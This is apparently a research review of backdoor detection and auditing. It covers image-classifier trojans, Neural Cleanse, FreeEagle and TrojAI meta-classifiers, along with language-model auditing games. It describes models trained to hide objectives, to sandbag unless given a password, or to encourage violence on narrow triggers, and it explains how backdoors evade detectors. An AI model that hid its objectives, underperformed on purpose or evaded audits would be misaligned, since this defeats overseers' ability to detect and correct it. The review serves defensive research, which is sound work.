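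*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that removed the list. Entrants had to name four secret natural-feature triggers by any method, knowing which classes the trojans produced, such as "lawn mower" and "drum". Two of the five entries named all four triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), two named three, and one named only the spoon. In a separate challenge, Yun's team used a refined version of the retrained generator to beat the earlier record of 49% in the multiple-choice quiz.

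Both entries that found all four secret triggers used a clean model. Nicolson's method translates words into directions in the network's internal activations and measures how far each direction pushes the network towards the suspicious class. Words that affect the trojaned network but not a clean ImageNet model are likely to describe the trigger. Yun's team also compared the predictions of trojaned and clean models. These defenders had a clean reference model but no triggered images. Even so, no entry solved the problem of style triggers.

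### A language model with a hidden objective

The second experiment is an auditing game from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). One group plants a problem in a model, and other teams who know nothing about the problem try to find it.

The planted objective was to get high scores from reward models, the automatic scorers that developers use to rate answers during training. The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to hide its objective when asked. The model also exploited flaws that it had seen only in the documents, so it seems to have learned the general objective as well as the specific behaviors it was trained on.

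The model had a hidden objective, not a triggered backdoor. It promoted bottled water or put chocolate in a savoury dish in reply to ordinary questions, without needing a trigger phrase. The teams could see this odd behaviour and had to find the reason for it.

Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used searches of the training data, prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective, and sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into recognisable concepts. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not find it.

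Four teams are too few to support a firm conclusion. Even if access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. That team also lacked both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from its failure which of them mattered. Anthropic later acknowledged in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) that auditors differ in skill, that none can play the same game twice, and that recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible.

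Anthropic therefore had AI agents play the game many times. A single agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of runs, and it often failed because it stuck to an early theory. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. The researchers had used this game to develop the agents, so the rates may not hold for other models.

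Anthropic has published a record of one run that shows how the data helped. The agent spent about 100 turns chatting with the model and listing its odd habits, and at first suspected a commercial bias. It then searched the training data for those habits, got more than 175 matches, and found a fictional study by "Thompson et al." that described them. A later search found descriptions of more than 25 other behaviours. None of the agent's tools read the network's internals. By the end, though, the agent blamed fabricated content in almost every field of knowledge, a far broader claim than the facts supported.

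### Why the two results differ

A heat map explains one answer at a time, so it can't show that the same smiley appears in every picture classified as a bullfrog. A person or agent who searches a training set can compare many examples and decide what to look for next. The people in the image experiment couldn't do this because Casper and colleagues didn't give them the triggered images or the poisoned training set.

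The contaminated data in the auditing game was also much easier to understand than a poisoned photograph. The invented documents described the model's habits and their origin in plain English. A poisoned photograph has only a trigger and a wrong label, with no explanation of how the two are connected.

Finally, the model's habits showed up in ordinary conversation, and each one gave the auditors a term to search for in the data. Auditors of a backdoored model would usually have to start reading the data without such a clue. The auditing game is good evidence that training data can explain behaviour someone has already noticed, but much weaker evidence that the data would lead an auditor to a backdoor whose effects nobody has seen.

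### Audits that change what the auditor can see

A cleaner test varies only the auditor's access. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) comes close to this. Its setting is a company that lets customers fine-tune its models and therefore holds the customer's data, the original model and the fine-tuned model. An AI agent examined eight malicious fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, 20 times each, with different sets of tools.

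| What the agent could use | Detection rate at 1% false positives | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the original and fine-tuned models | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| The fine-tuning data | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Both | 20.3% | 0.788 |
| Both, plus a safety test adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| All tools, including summaries of the whole dataset | 56.2% | 0.811 |

When the agent could only question the two models, it did little better than guessing. A standard safety test, also without the data, had a detection rate of 19.4% and an ROC-AUC of 0.761, somewhat below the scores for the data alone. With the data, the agent could also work out what to try. One attack was a true backdoor with a fixed trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. In at least one audit, the agent identified this string and reported that the model gave harmful answers to prompts beginning with it.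 This is the best evidence here that seeing the data helps against a triggered backdoor, because the auditor had no odd behaviour to start from.

The benefit still depended on what the agent could do with the data. Letting it question the models as well slightly lowered both scores compared with the data alone, but a test adapted to the suspected attack more than doubled the detection rate. When only 1% of a dataset was malicious, an agent that viewed one example at a time usually missed the attack, but summaries of the whole dataset helped it succeed. The agent did worst on number sequences written by a misaligned model, which contained no visible sign of harm. There were only 100 audits of harmless models for each set of tools, so a 1% false positive rate means one false alarm.

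Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found a similar contrast. They trained models to encourage political violence or sabotage when a user's extreme views would benefit a particular politician, and to act normally otherwise. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it. Five prompting techniques detected nothing when the auditor didn't know which politician the model favoured, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation would trigger the behaviour. When the auditor knew the politician, the best result for any technique on any model was 17% (5 of 30 answers).

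A language model that read the training data did better. Lamerton and Roger had it rate how worrying 100 random conversations from each dataset were. With 12.5% poison, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. With 3.125% poison, one of the three was. On average, samples of this size would contain about twelve and three poisoned conversations, so the language model gave its top rating to roughly a third to two fifths of them. That is enough to start an investigation, but the conditions were favourable because the poisoned conversations openly encouraged extreme acts and were common enough to turn up in a small sample. A random hundred documents from the web-scale datasets of Souly and colleagues would almost certainly contain no poison.

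Auditors sometimes succeed without the training data. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent 56 models with hidden behaviours and tried 13 sets of tools, none of which included the training data. The agent could make ten guesses about each model. With ordinary chat, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had the model continue many different pieces of raw text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the model's internals did worse than the best prompting tools.

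The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Across all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Marks and colleagues also used documents, so their game may have been easier than an audit of a model that learned from examples.

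One behaviour in the benchmark, giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, works much like a backdoor. The agent rarely found it by chatting with the model, and tools for reading the model's internals didn't help. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another when it used a tool that makes the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, much like those in its training data. An auditor can therefore sometimes recover a clue about the training data from the model itself.

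Access to the weights doesn't guarantee success either. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which deliberately did badly on tests unless the prompt contained a password. The auditors had the weights and a weaker model they knew to be harmless, but didn't know how the five had been trained. After 160 person-hours, they had classified one of the five correctly. They had missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones, which the first team had given odd behaviors as decoys. When the auditors could also train the models, they classified two correctly, the same score they would have got by flagging all five.

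This game had one team of auditors, whose opponents were trying to fool them, so it can't be compared directly with the game of Marks and colleagues. Auditing went better in an easier case, where nobody had trained the models to hide their sabotage. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an AI agent caught three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of two harmless ones.

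Examples of the feared behaviour can partly make up for missing training data. The method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) briefly trains the suspect model on such examples, which can expose a hidden behaviour without the context that normally triggers it. It needs a separate dataset for each behaviour the auditor checks for, and its error rates are unknown. Taylor and colleagues found that training on one correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both underperforming models. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had deliberately underperformed.

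## Neural Cleanse: reconstructing the trigger from the model and clean data

Neural Cleanse checks a trained image classifier for a backdoor without using its training set. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier put almost any image in that class. If one class needs a far smaller patch than the others, that class is probably the target of a backdoor, and the patch is a reconstruction of the trigger.

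*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) is designed for users of outsourced or downloaded models. Such a user has the model's weights, some correctly labelled images for checking accuracy, and enough computing power to run the search for a trigger. Many later detectors take the same approach, including TABOR, the inversion method used in the experiment by Casper and colleagues.

### Searching for the smallest patch

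The search describes a patch with two sets of numbers. The mask m gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, and the pattern Δ gives it a colour. Adding the patch to an image x produces

A(x) = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays. Where it is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel, and values in between blend the two. For each possible target class t, the search looks for the m and Δ that minimise

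loss(f(A(x)), t) + λ · |m|

over the defender's clean images. The first term is small when the classifier f assigns the altered images to t. In the second term, |m| is the sum of all the mask values, so a solid patch of 4 by 4 pixels has size 16. The weight λ sets how heavily size counts. The program adjusts λ as it runs, so that the patch gets as small as possible while still moving more than 99% of the clean images to t.

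The search must run once for every class. For a face recogniser with 1,283 people, this took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Wang, Yao and colleagues cut the time to 1.3 hours by stopping the search early and finishing it only for the most suspicious classes and a random sample of the rest.

### Finding the outlier

Every class has some patch that works, even in a clean model, so the defender has to decide whether the smallest one is suspiciously small. Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median:

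anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

Suppose nine classes have mask sizes of 80, 84, 88, 90, 92, 95, 97, 100 and 104, and the target class has 20. The median of the ten sizes is 91. The distances from the median, in order, are 1, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 71, so the MAD is 6.5. The target class has an index of 71 / (1.4826 × 6.5), or about 7.4, and the defender rejects the model. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the same class would score just under 3, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation.

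Now suppose the attacker used a large trigger, and the target class has a mask size of 85. The median is still 91, the MAD is 6, and the target's index is about 0.7. The smallest mask, at 80, now belongs to a clean class, and its index is only about 1.2. The model passes, although the backdoor works as well as before.

### The original results

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. Four of the backdoored models recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, and their trigger was a white square covering roughly 1% of the image. The other two were face recognisers from an earlier attack, with triggers covering 7%. The anomaly index was above 3 for all six backdoored models and below 2 for every clean one. The main experiments ran the search on training images, which someone who downloads a model wouldn't have, but the results were the same when the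 search used half of the test images instead.

The reconstructed patches worked on more than 97.5% of images. In the models with white squares, they appeared in the right place and looked roughly like the originals. In the other two models, they appeared in the wrong place and were much smaller, with mask sizes of 311 and 574 compared with 3,481 and 3,598 for the real triggers. Neural Cleanse can therefore detect a backdoor without showing the defender what the attacker's trigger looks like.

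Even an inexact reconstruction of the trigger can help repair a model. The researchers briefly retrained each model on clean images, adding the reconstructed trigger to some of them but keeping their correct labels. The attack success rate fell to 6.7% or less in all six models. Retraining on clean images alone left the rate above 93% in the four models whose triggers were white squares.

Neural Cleanse was less exact about which classes were affected. In the face recogniser with 1,283 people, it flagged the target and 23 clean classes. This many false positives is unsurprising with a fixed cut-off of 2, since about 29 of 1,283 clean classes would fall that far below the median by chance if mask sizes were normally distributed.

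These results depend on four conditions: the defender has clean labelled images, the trigger is a small fixed patch, the trigger sends images of every class to the same target, and the backdoor is active when the defender runs the scan. Later work has tested what happens when each condition fails.

### Triggers that are not small patches

In their own tests of Neural Cleanse, Wang, Yao and colleagues found that the anomaly index fell below the cut-off on traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels once the trigger grew beyond 14 by 14, about 19% of the image. This size limit depends on how large the clean classes' masks are. It was about 18% of the image for digits and 39% for the face recogniser with 1,283 people. The researchers note that people can spot a larger trigger more easily, which is true of a white square but not necessarily of other triggers.

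Neural Cleanse is less suited to triggers that change the whole picture slightly. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) studies feature-space triggers, such as a photo filter, a slight warping of the image or a pattern that differs from one image to the next. A single mask and pattern can't describe these triggers, because it puts the same pixels in the same place on every image. A filter also changes nearly every pixel, so a penalty on mask size steers the search away from it.

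In work funded by the TrojAI programme, researchers tested four trigger-reconstruction detectors on CIFAR-10 classifiers. For each kind of trigger, they used 20 backdoored and 20 clean models, so guessing would be right half the time. The detectors classified 93% to 100% of the models correctly when the trigger was a patch, but only 50% to 83% when it was a filter, a warp or an image-dependent pattern.

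The paper's own detector, FeatureRE, searches the network's internal activations as well as the image. It looks for a transformation that keeps images close to the originals, sends them to one class, and always produces nearly the same values in a small group of activations. FeatureRE classified 98% of the models correctly when the trigger was a patch, and 93% to 95% with the three harder triggers.

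FeatureRE relaxes the assumption of a fixed patch but adds one about how a backdoor appears inside the network. When the researchers trained models to violate this assumption, FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell to 65%. Evading detection this way also made the attacker's models less accurate on clean images, at 87% compared with 94% for an ordinary backdoored model.

### Triggers that work only on some classes

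Neural Cleanse looks for a patch that works on images of every class. But an attacker can plant a class-specific backdoor, whose trigger affects only images from certain source classes. The real trigger then fails on most of the defender's images, and a patch that works on all of them has to be much larger.

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (*FREEEAGLE*, 2023) ran Neural Cleanse on models with this kind of backdoor and on models with filter triggers. They used labelled models to set the detection threshold, aiming for a false positive rate of at most 5%. The table gives the share of backdoored models that Neural Cleanse detected.

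| Images | Patch, all classes | Filter, all classes | Patch, certain classes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (43 classes) | 100% | 51% | 21% |
| ImageNet subset (20 classes) | 75% | 23% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 90% | 13% | 7% |
| Handwritten digits (10 classes) | 83% | 32% | 23% |

Neural Cleanse still works fairly well on the kind of trigger it was built for, but it misses most backdoors if the attacker changes either the trigger's form or the classes the trigger affects.

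Wang, Yao and colleagues had foreseen the class-specific case and proposed searching every pair of source and target classes. This worked on the only model they tried it on, a digit classifier. For 43 traffic signs, it requires 1,806 searches instead of 43. They suggested that a divide-and-conquer search could reduce the computation, but did not evaluate one in detail.

Planting many backdoors at once also defeats the outlier test, because small masks are no longer unusual. On traffic signs, detection became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets. The search still reconstructed the triggers correctly, so a person inspecting the patches could notice backdoors that the anomaly index did not flag.

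### Few classes and deep networks

Neural Cleanse can also fail when the attack meets all of these conditions. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) used a small fixed patch that works on every class, with no tricks to evade detection, and varied only the task and the network.

Neural Cleanse's outlier test can never flag a classifier with two classes. Suppose the masks have sizes 20 and 90. The median is 55 and both sizes are 35 away from it, so the median absolute deviation (MAD) is also 35. The anomaly index is then 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, and any other pair of unequal sizes gives the same result. The test therefore can't show whether a classifier that sorts scans into "tumour" and "no tumour" has a backdoor, however small the trigger's mask is.

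Qiu and colleagues also tested networks deeper than those in the original experiments, which had at most 16 layers. They trained clean and backdoored versions of four networks, with between 19 and 152 layers, on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. Neural Cleanse distinguished the clean version from the backdoored one in only one of the eight cases, the 19-layer network on CIFAR-10. It flagged both versions in two cases and passed both in the other five. The reconstructed patches also looked less like the real trigger as the networks got deeper.

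One clean and one backdoored model per case are too few to estimate an error rate. Fu and colleagues later had better results with a 50-layer network, where Neural Cleanse detected 75% of the patch backdoors. The failures still matter because a user who checked the stated assumptions would have found that they all held and trusted the result. Qiu and colleagues nevertheless rate Neural Cleanse as the most robust of the three detectors they examined, ahead of ABS, which stimulates individual neurons to find those a backdoor has taken over, and MNTD, a meta-classifier.

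### A backdoor that waits for the user

A scan of a downloaded model can find a backdoor only if the model already responds to the trigger. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that becomes active only after the user adapts the model to a new task.

The user adapts the downloaded model through visual prompt learning, keeping its weights fixed and learning a border of pixels to add to every image. The user also chooses which of the model's original classes will represent each new class. The attacker takes no part in the adaptation, but prepares the model in advance for the kind of border the user is likely to learn.

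Yang, Wen and colleagues added the trigger to ImageNet test images before adaptation, and the backdoored model assigned 0.10% of them to the target class, the same share as a clean model. After adaptation to CIFAR-10, one of the backdoored models had an attack success rate of 98.7%. A user who scans the downloaded model before adapting it would therefore be checking it when the trigger has no visible effect.

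Neural Cleanse also failed when used for the obvious precaution of scanning the model again after adapting it. The researchers ran it on six adapted models, and the anomaly index was between 1.03 and 1.45, well below the cut-off. They attribute the failure of most defences to the backdoor's dormancy, and Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) says that the clean results covered the period before activation. Neither account fits the Neural Cleanse test, because the learned border was already in place during the scan and the small white square was enough to activate the backdoor.

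Part of the result can be explained by the fact that three of the six backdoors had no single target and moved each class to the next one instead, so no class should stand out in the outlier test. The other three had one target and a small fixed patch, which Neural Cleanse should be able to find. The paper reports no scan of an adapted model with an ordinary backdoor, so it is unclear whether BadBone evades Neural Cleanse or whether Neural Cleanse works poorly on models adapted in this way.

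The attack works only if the attacker has a good idea of the user's task and the user matches old classes to new ones as the supplier recommends. When the researchers prepared a model with pictures of faces and then adapted it to CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 79%, but accuracy on ordinary images was only 11.5%. A user would notice such low accuracy, which is close to guessing among ten classes. Help Net Security describes the work as a laboratory demonstration, with no record of the attack in deployed systems.

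### Scanning without clean images

The remaining requirement is a supply of clean labelled images. A company that has data for its own task can meet it easily, but it is harder for the operator of a model-sharing site. Fu and colleagues point out that uploaded models often come without test images, and that substitutes are hard to find for tasks such as diagnosing a rare disease.

#### Recovering images from the model

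Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *DeepInspect*, replace the clean images with ones recovered from the suspect model. Their method, DeepInspect, has three steps:

1. For each class, adjust an artificial image until the model is confident that it belongs to that class. These images take the place of the clean data.
2. Train a second network to produce triggers. It receives random numbers and a target class, and it learns to make patches that move the recovered images to that class while staying small.
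3. Compare the sizes of the patches across classes with a test based on the median absolute deviation, again with a cut-off of 2.

The defender needs to know the size of the input images, the number of classes and the model's confidence scores. Chen, Fu and colleagues call the method black-box because it doesn't examine the model's internal layers, but it relies on gradients, which show how a small change to an image would change the scores. Someone who can only send images and read the scores would have to estimate the gradients with many extra queries.

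DeepInspect separated the clean models from the backdoored ones in all five original test cases. The paper also compared it with Neural Cleanse, giving both methods the recovered images. On traffic signs, Neural Cleanse missed triggers of three sizes, including the smallest, 2 by 2 pixels, while DeepInspect missed none. Of the three digit models backdoored with several target classes, Neural Cleanse missed all three, and DeepInspect missed only the one with seven targets.

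The comparison shows that Neural Cleanse performs poorly with artificial images, but Chen, Fu and colleagues report that it and DeepInspect performed about equally well with clean data. Like Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect assumes that the trigger is unusually small. When Wang, Mei and colleagues tested four detectors, DeepInspect's accuracy fell from 95% on patches to between 55% and 73% on the harder triggers.

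#### Starting from random noise

*Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents two detectors, one that needs a single clean image per class and one that needs none. The first computes one patch that works on many images and a separate patch for each image. If a class is the target of a backdoor, both kinds of patch should exploit the same shortcut and therefore produce similar activations inside the network.

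The second detector, DF-TND, can start from random noise. It searches for a small change to the noise that makes neurons near the end of the network respond as strongly as possible, then looks for an outlier among the class scores. The defender needs the model's weights, and the search can find a backdoor only if it is a shortcut that works on any input and produces unusually strong responses.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues report an average ROC-AUC of 0.99 for both detectors. Fu and colleagues got much worse results when they ran DF-TND on models they had trained themselves. For patches that work on every class, it caught 76% of backdoored 50-layer networks trained on ImageNet, but only 23% of backdoored models trained on traffic signs, 5% on digits and none on CIFAR-10. The different measures can't explain this gap, because a detector with an ROC-AUC of 0.99 must catch at least 80% of backdoored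 models at a false positive rate of 5%. DF-TND's performance therefore seems to depend heavily on the models. Fu and colleagues suspect that it needs a deep network to reconstruct a useful image.

#### Skipping the image altogether

Fu and colleagues' detector, FreeEagle, cuts the network at a middle layer and examines only the later part, without reconstructing an image or a trigger. For each class, it searches for activations at the cut that make the later layers predict that class with confidence. It then records how much probability the other classes receive.

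In a backdoored model, the target class tends to receive more than its share, because the later layers have learned to favour the trigger's features over ordinary ones. FreeEagle averages what each class receives from the others and computes

score = (largest average − third quartile) / (third quartile − first quartile)

If the quartiles are 0.01 and 0.02 and the largest average is 0.08, the score is 6. Clean models also have pairs of similar classes, such as cats and dogs, which raise some of the averages, so a backdoored model sometimes scores lower than a clean one. FreeEagle therefore measures how far the score is from a typical clean value in either direction. Fu and colleagues set that value at 1.0 for colour images and 1.5 for greyscale.

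FreeEagle caught 97% to 99% of the backdoors with a patch that works on every class, 79% to 100% of those with a filter, and 71% to 89% of those with a class-specific patch. Neural Cleanse did far worse on the last two kinds, even though it had clean images. With a single threshold for every kind of model and backdoor, FreeEagle caught 65%, Neural Cleanse 28% and DF-TND 11%. FreeEagle took about 18 minutes on a traffic-sign model that took Neural Cleanse 10 hours.

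FreeEagle assumes that the later layers reveal the backdoor. When the researchers confined a backdoor to the part of the network before the cut, FreeEagle caught fewer than half of the models. Confining the backdoor to so few layers also weakened it, and its attack success rate on traffic signs fell to around 5%. The quartile calculation also needs a reasonable number of classes, so FreeEagle struggles with two-class models in much the same way as Neural Cleanse. Fu and colleagues reply that labelled images are easier to collect when there are only a few classes, but they may still be hard to collect for a rare disease.

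With a single threshold, FreeEagle's false positive rate was 4%, which would mean about 4,000 false alarms on a site with 100,000 clean models. The site's operator could use FreeEagle to choose models for closer inspection but could hardly delete every model it flagged.

FreeEagle also depends indirectly on data. Fu and colleagues chose its thresholds using 30% of the clean and backdoored models they had trained, and tested it on the rest. An operator who wanted to repeat this for a new kind of classifier would need clean and backdoored models of that kind, and training them takes images. The operator of the rare-disease classifier couldn't get those images.

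## TrojAI: detectors trained on collections of labelled models

Fu and colleagues used labelled models only to set FreeEagle's thresholds. A meta-classifier, by contrast, is a detector that learns entirely from many models labelled clean or poisoned, much as a spam filter learns from labelled emails. Researchers often train and test such detectors on models from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA announced in 2019 and started in 2020.

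### How the programme worked

TrojAI asked for detectors that could tell whether a finished model contained a trojan without access to its training data, which the buyer of a model rarely has. Reese and colleagues considered, for example, someone who downloads a popular model, fine-tunes it to add a trojan and uploads the result under a similar name. The programme did only limited work on finding poisoned data.

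The programme ran as a series of competitive rounds. For each detection round, the US standards agency NIST and its partners trained a group of models, about half of them with trojans, and usually split the group into three sets. They published the training set with its labels so that teams could build detectors. They kept the test set secret and ran the teams' software on it on machines with no internet connection. Detection therefore had to be fully automated, because teams could not examine the test models by eye. They also kept a holdout set to check whether a team had tuned its detector to the test set through repeated submissions.

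In all, the testers made 19,264 models. They started with image classifiers and moved on to models that analyse text, detect objects, play simple games or recognise malware, and finally to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

According to NIST's *image-classification-sep2022*, teams received 288 traffic-sign classifiers to train their detectors on, each with a label, 20 clean images and a record of how NIST had built it. Each poisoned classifier also came with a picture of every trigger and 20 triggered images per trigger. When NIST ran the detectors on test models, it withheld the files that would reveal whether a model was poisoned. A TrojAI defender therefore didn't need the suspect model's training data, but started with hundreds of labelled examples of the same kind of model.

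The testers later provided fewer labelled models on purpose, to encourage detectors that could work with fewer. The first round, in June 2020, had 1,000 labelled models and a text round in March 2021 had 1,656, but some of the last rounds had only a handful.

### Learning from a model's answers

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, built a meta-classifier called MNTD. It only has to send inputs to the suspect model and read the probabilities that come back. The researchers had in mind the operator of a model marketplace, or a customer with too little data to train a good model. Such a defender has no labelled models to begin with and makes them as follows:

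1. Train a set of "shadow models" for the same task as the suspect model. Keep some clean and poison the others, drawing the details of each trojan at random from a wide range.
2. Send every shadow model the same ten inputs and record the probability it gives each class. With ten classes, this produces 100 numbers per model.
3. Train a classifier to tell clean models from poisoned ones by these numbers. While doing so, keep adjusting the ten inputs so that the two groups answer them as differently as possible.
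4. Send the final ten inputs to the suspect model and classify its answers.

Adjusting the inputs requires full access to the shadow models, which the defender has from training them. The shadow models can be much less accurate than the suspect model, so a small clean dataset is enough. Xu and colleagues used a dataset 2% the size of the suspect model's training set. MNTD averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.97 on image, speech, text and tabular tasks. It also detected types of attack that the researchers had left out of the shadow models.

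An attacker who has a copy of the meta-classifier can train a backdoored model to fool it. To counter this, Xu and colleagues made a version that chooses part of the meta-classifier at random when it runs and then fine-tunes the rest, so the attacker can't prepare for the exact meta-classifier used. This version had a ROC-AUC of about 0.90 against attackers who knew everything except the random part, but it did slightly worse than the ordinary version on ordinary trojans.

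Xu and colleagues write that MNTD makes no assumptions about the attack strategy. This is true in that the defender doesn't have to name one trigger or target class, but the defender still has to choose the range of trojans to put into the shadow models, and the good results on unfamiliar attacks cover only the attacks they tested. To avoid this problem, they also tried training on clean models alone and flagging any model that looked different, which worked well in some cases and failed in others.

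### Learning from a model's weights

A defender who has the model file can compare the weights directly, without querying the model. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tests a very simple classifier for this, a logistic regression. It multiplies each weight of the suspect model by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the model is poisoned.

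A network may have hundreds of millions of weights, and a few hundred labelled models are too few to fit a coefficient for each one. Huster and colleagues therefore pick the 25 blocks of weights that best separate the labelled models, then keep the 1,000 weights within these blocks that are most informative on their own.

Two further steps make the weights of different models comparable. If all the models were fine-tuned from one public model, the researchers subtract that model's weights, which leaves only the changes from fine-tuning. They also divide each block by its standard deviation. Without the subtraction, ROC-AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 in one round and from 0.97 to 0.90 in another, so the method works best when the defender has a reference model as well as labelled ones.

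Models trained from scratch are hard to compare weight by weight, because the units in a layer can end up in any order without changing what the network computes. Suppose a layer in one model has the weights 0.5, −0.8 and 0.3, and the same layer in another model has 0.3, 0.5 and −0.8. They look unrelated when compared position by position, but sorting turns both into −0.8, 0.3 and 0.5. Sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for a set of digit classifiers trained from scratch, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for a set of traffic-sign classifiers. It tends to make detection slightly worse when the models share a common origin, because their units are already in matching positions and sorting discards that information.

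The table shows how the standard version, without sorting, did on six TrojAI rounds.

| Round | Task | Labelled models | ROC-AUC of linear classifier | Best competing detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 288 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 121 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Simulated game | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 120 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
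| 16 | Simulated game | 222 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

These are strong results for such a simple method, especially since most competing teams had tailored their detectors to each round. But nobody has a good explanation of what the classifier picks up. Huster and colleagues had expected poisoned models to have larger weights, since they must react strongly to a small trigger. In round 11, the average size of the weights was useless for telling poisoned models from clean ones. A classifier given the size of the weights in each block separately still got 64% of models right, so the sizes did contain some information. Without an explanation, a defender can't predict which changes to a model would make the signal disappear.

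### When the suspect model is unlike the labelled ones

Meta-classifiers assume that the suspect model resembles the labelled models. In TrojAI this was usually true by design. NIST describes the test models in round 11 as coming from an "identical generating distribution" to the training models, so the same process, with the same range of settings, produced both. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger can't be sure that it resembles the labelled models.

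According to Huster and colleagues, the test models in round 13 had different triggers from the training models and differed in other ways too. The linear classifier scored 0.52, barely better than guessing, although it had scored 0.96 on object detectors in round 10. The only detector to score above 0.8 used a form of trigger inversion, which depends less on test models resembling the training models.

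A new trigger alone doesn't always defeat the linear classifier. In another experiment, Huster and colleagues trained it on clothing classifiers with one trigger, a checkerboard or a watermark, and tested it on classifiers with the other. With sorting, its ROC-AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00. Both groups of clothing classifiers used the same two network designs and the same training data, and all had an attack success rate of 100%, so almost nothing changed except the trigger.

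Reese and colleagues tested the same assumption across three early rounds of image classification by running the detectors submitted to each round on the models from the other two. One team's detectors for the December 2020 round did well on that round's models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's detectors for the February 2021 round did well on that round's models and the August models, and passably on the December ones. The later detectors had more kinds of models to learn from, which helped some teams. The researchers couldn't run the detectors on other tasks because each one worked only on the kind of model it was built for.

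They also looked for overfitting within a round, where a detector memorises its labelled models and fails on new ones. Three early submissions from one team did very well on the training set and poorly on both hidden sets. The team's next submission did worse on the training set but better on the hidden sets. The researchers found no sign that teams had overfitted to the test set through repeated submissions, since results on the test and holdout sets were similar.

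A small collection of labelled models isn't enough, even if it closely matches the suspect model. The linear classifier generally needs about 50 labelled models of the same design. Round 9 had 210 text models spread across nine combinations of task and network, or about 23 for each, and many of the nine classifiers performed poorly. With the test models added to the training set, every classifier had an ROC-AUC of at least 0.6, and the average was 0.77.

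Building such a collection is realistic for some defenders. The operator of a model-sharing site may host thousands of fine-tuned copies of one popular model, and could make 50 labelled copies and use them to check the rest. Reese and colleagues note that a shared origin also makes weight analysis much easier. A company that wants to check a single unusual model would have to train 50 more like it, and a company able to do that could train its own model to use instead.

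### Weaker backdoors

The people who build a collection also decide which backdoors work well enough to include. In TrojAI, a poisoned model usually had to respond to its trigger reliably. In one round with language models, the attack success rate had to exceed 95% for every trigger in the model. But a backdoor that works one time in four may be enough for an attacker if thousands of people use the model or if the attacker can try the trigger many times.

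Reese and colleagues tested detectors on models that NIST had trained but left out of two rounds because their backdoors were too weak. In the language-model round, four teams had detectors with a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0. Reese and colleagues reran these four detectors on 12 models in which every trigger had an attack success rate below 95%. The scores varied widely, and the worst detector did roughly as well as guessing.

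The perfect scores came from an official test set that also had only 12 models. NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* describes them as 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, half of them poisoned. For a perfect score, a detector had to rank the six poisoned models above the six clean ones. Random guessing would do this about once in 924 tries, so the detectors had almost certainly found a real difference, but a test this small can't show how often they would fail on a larger one.

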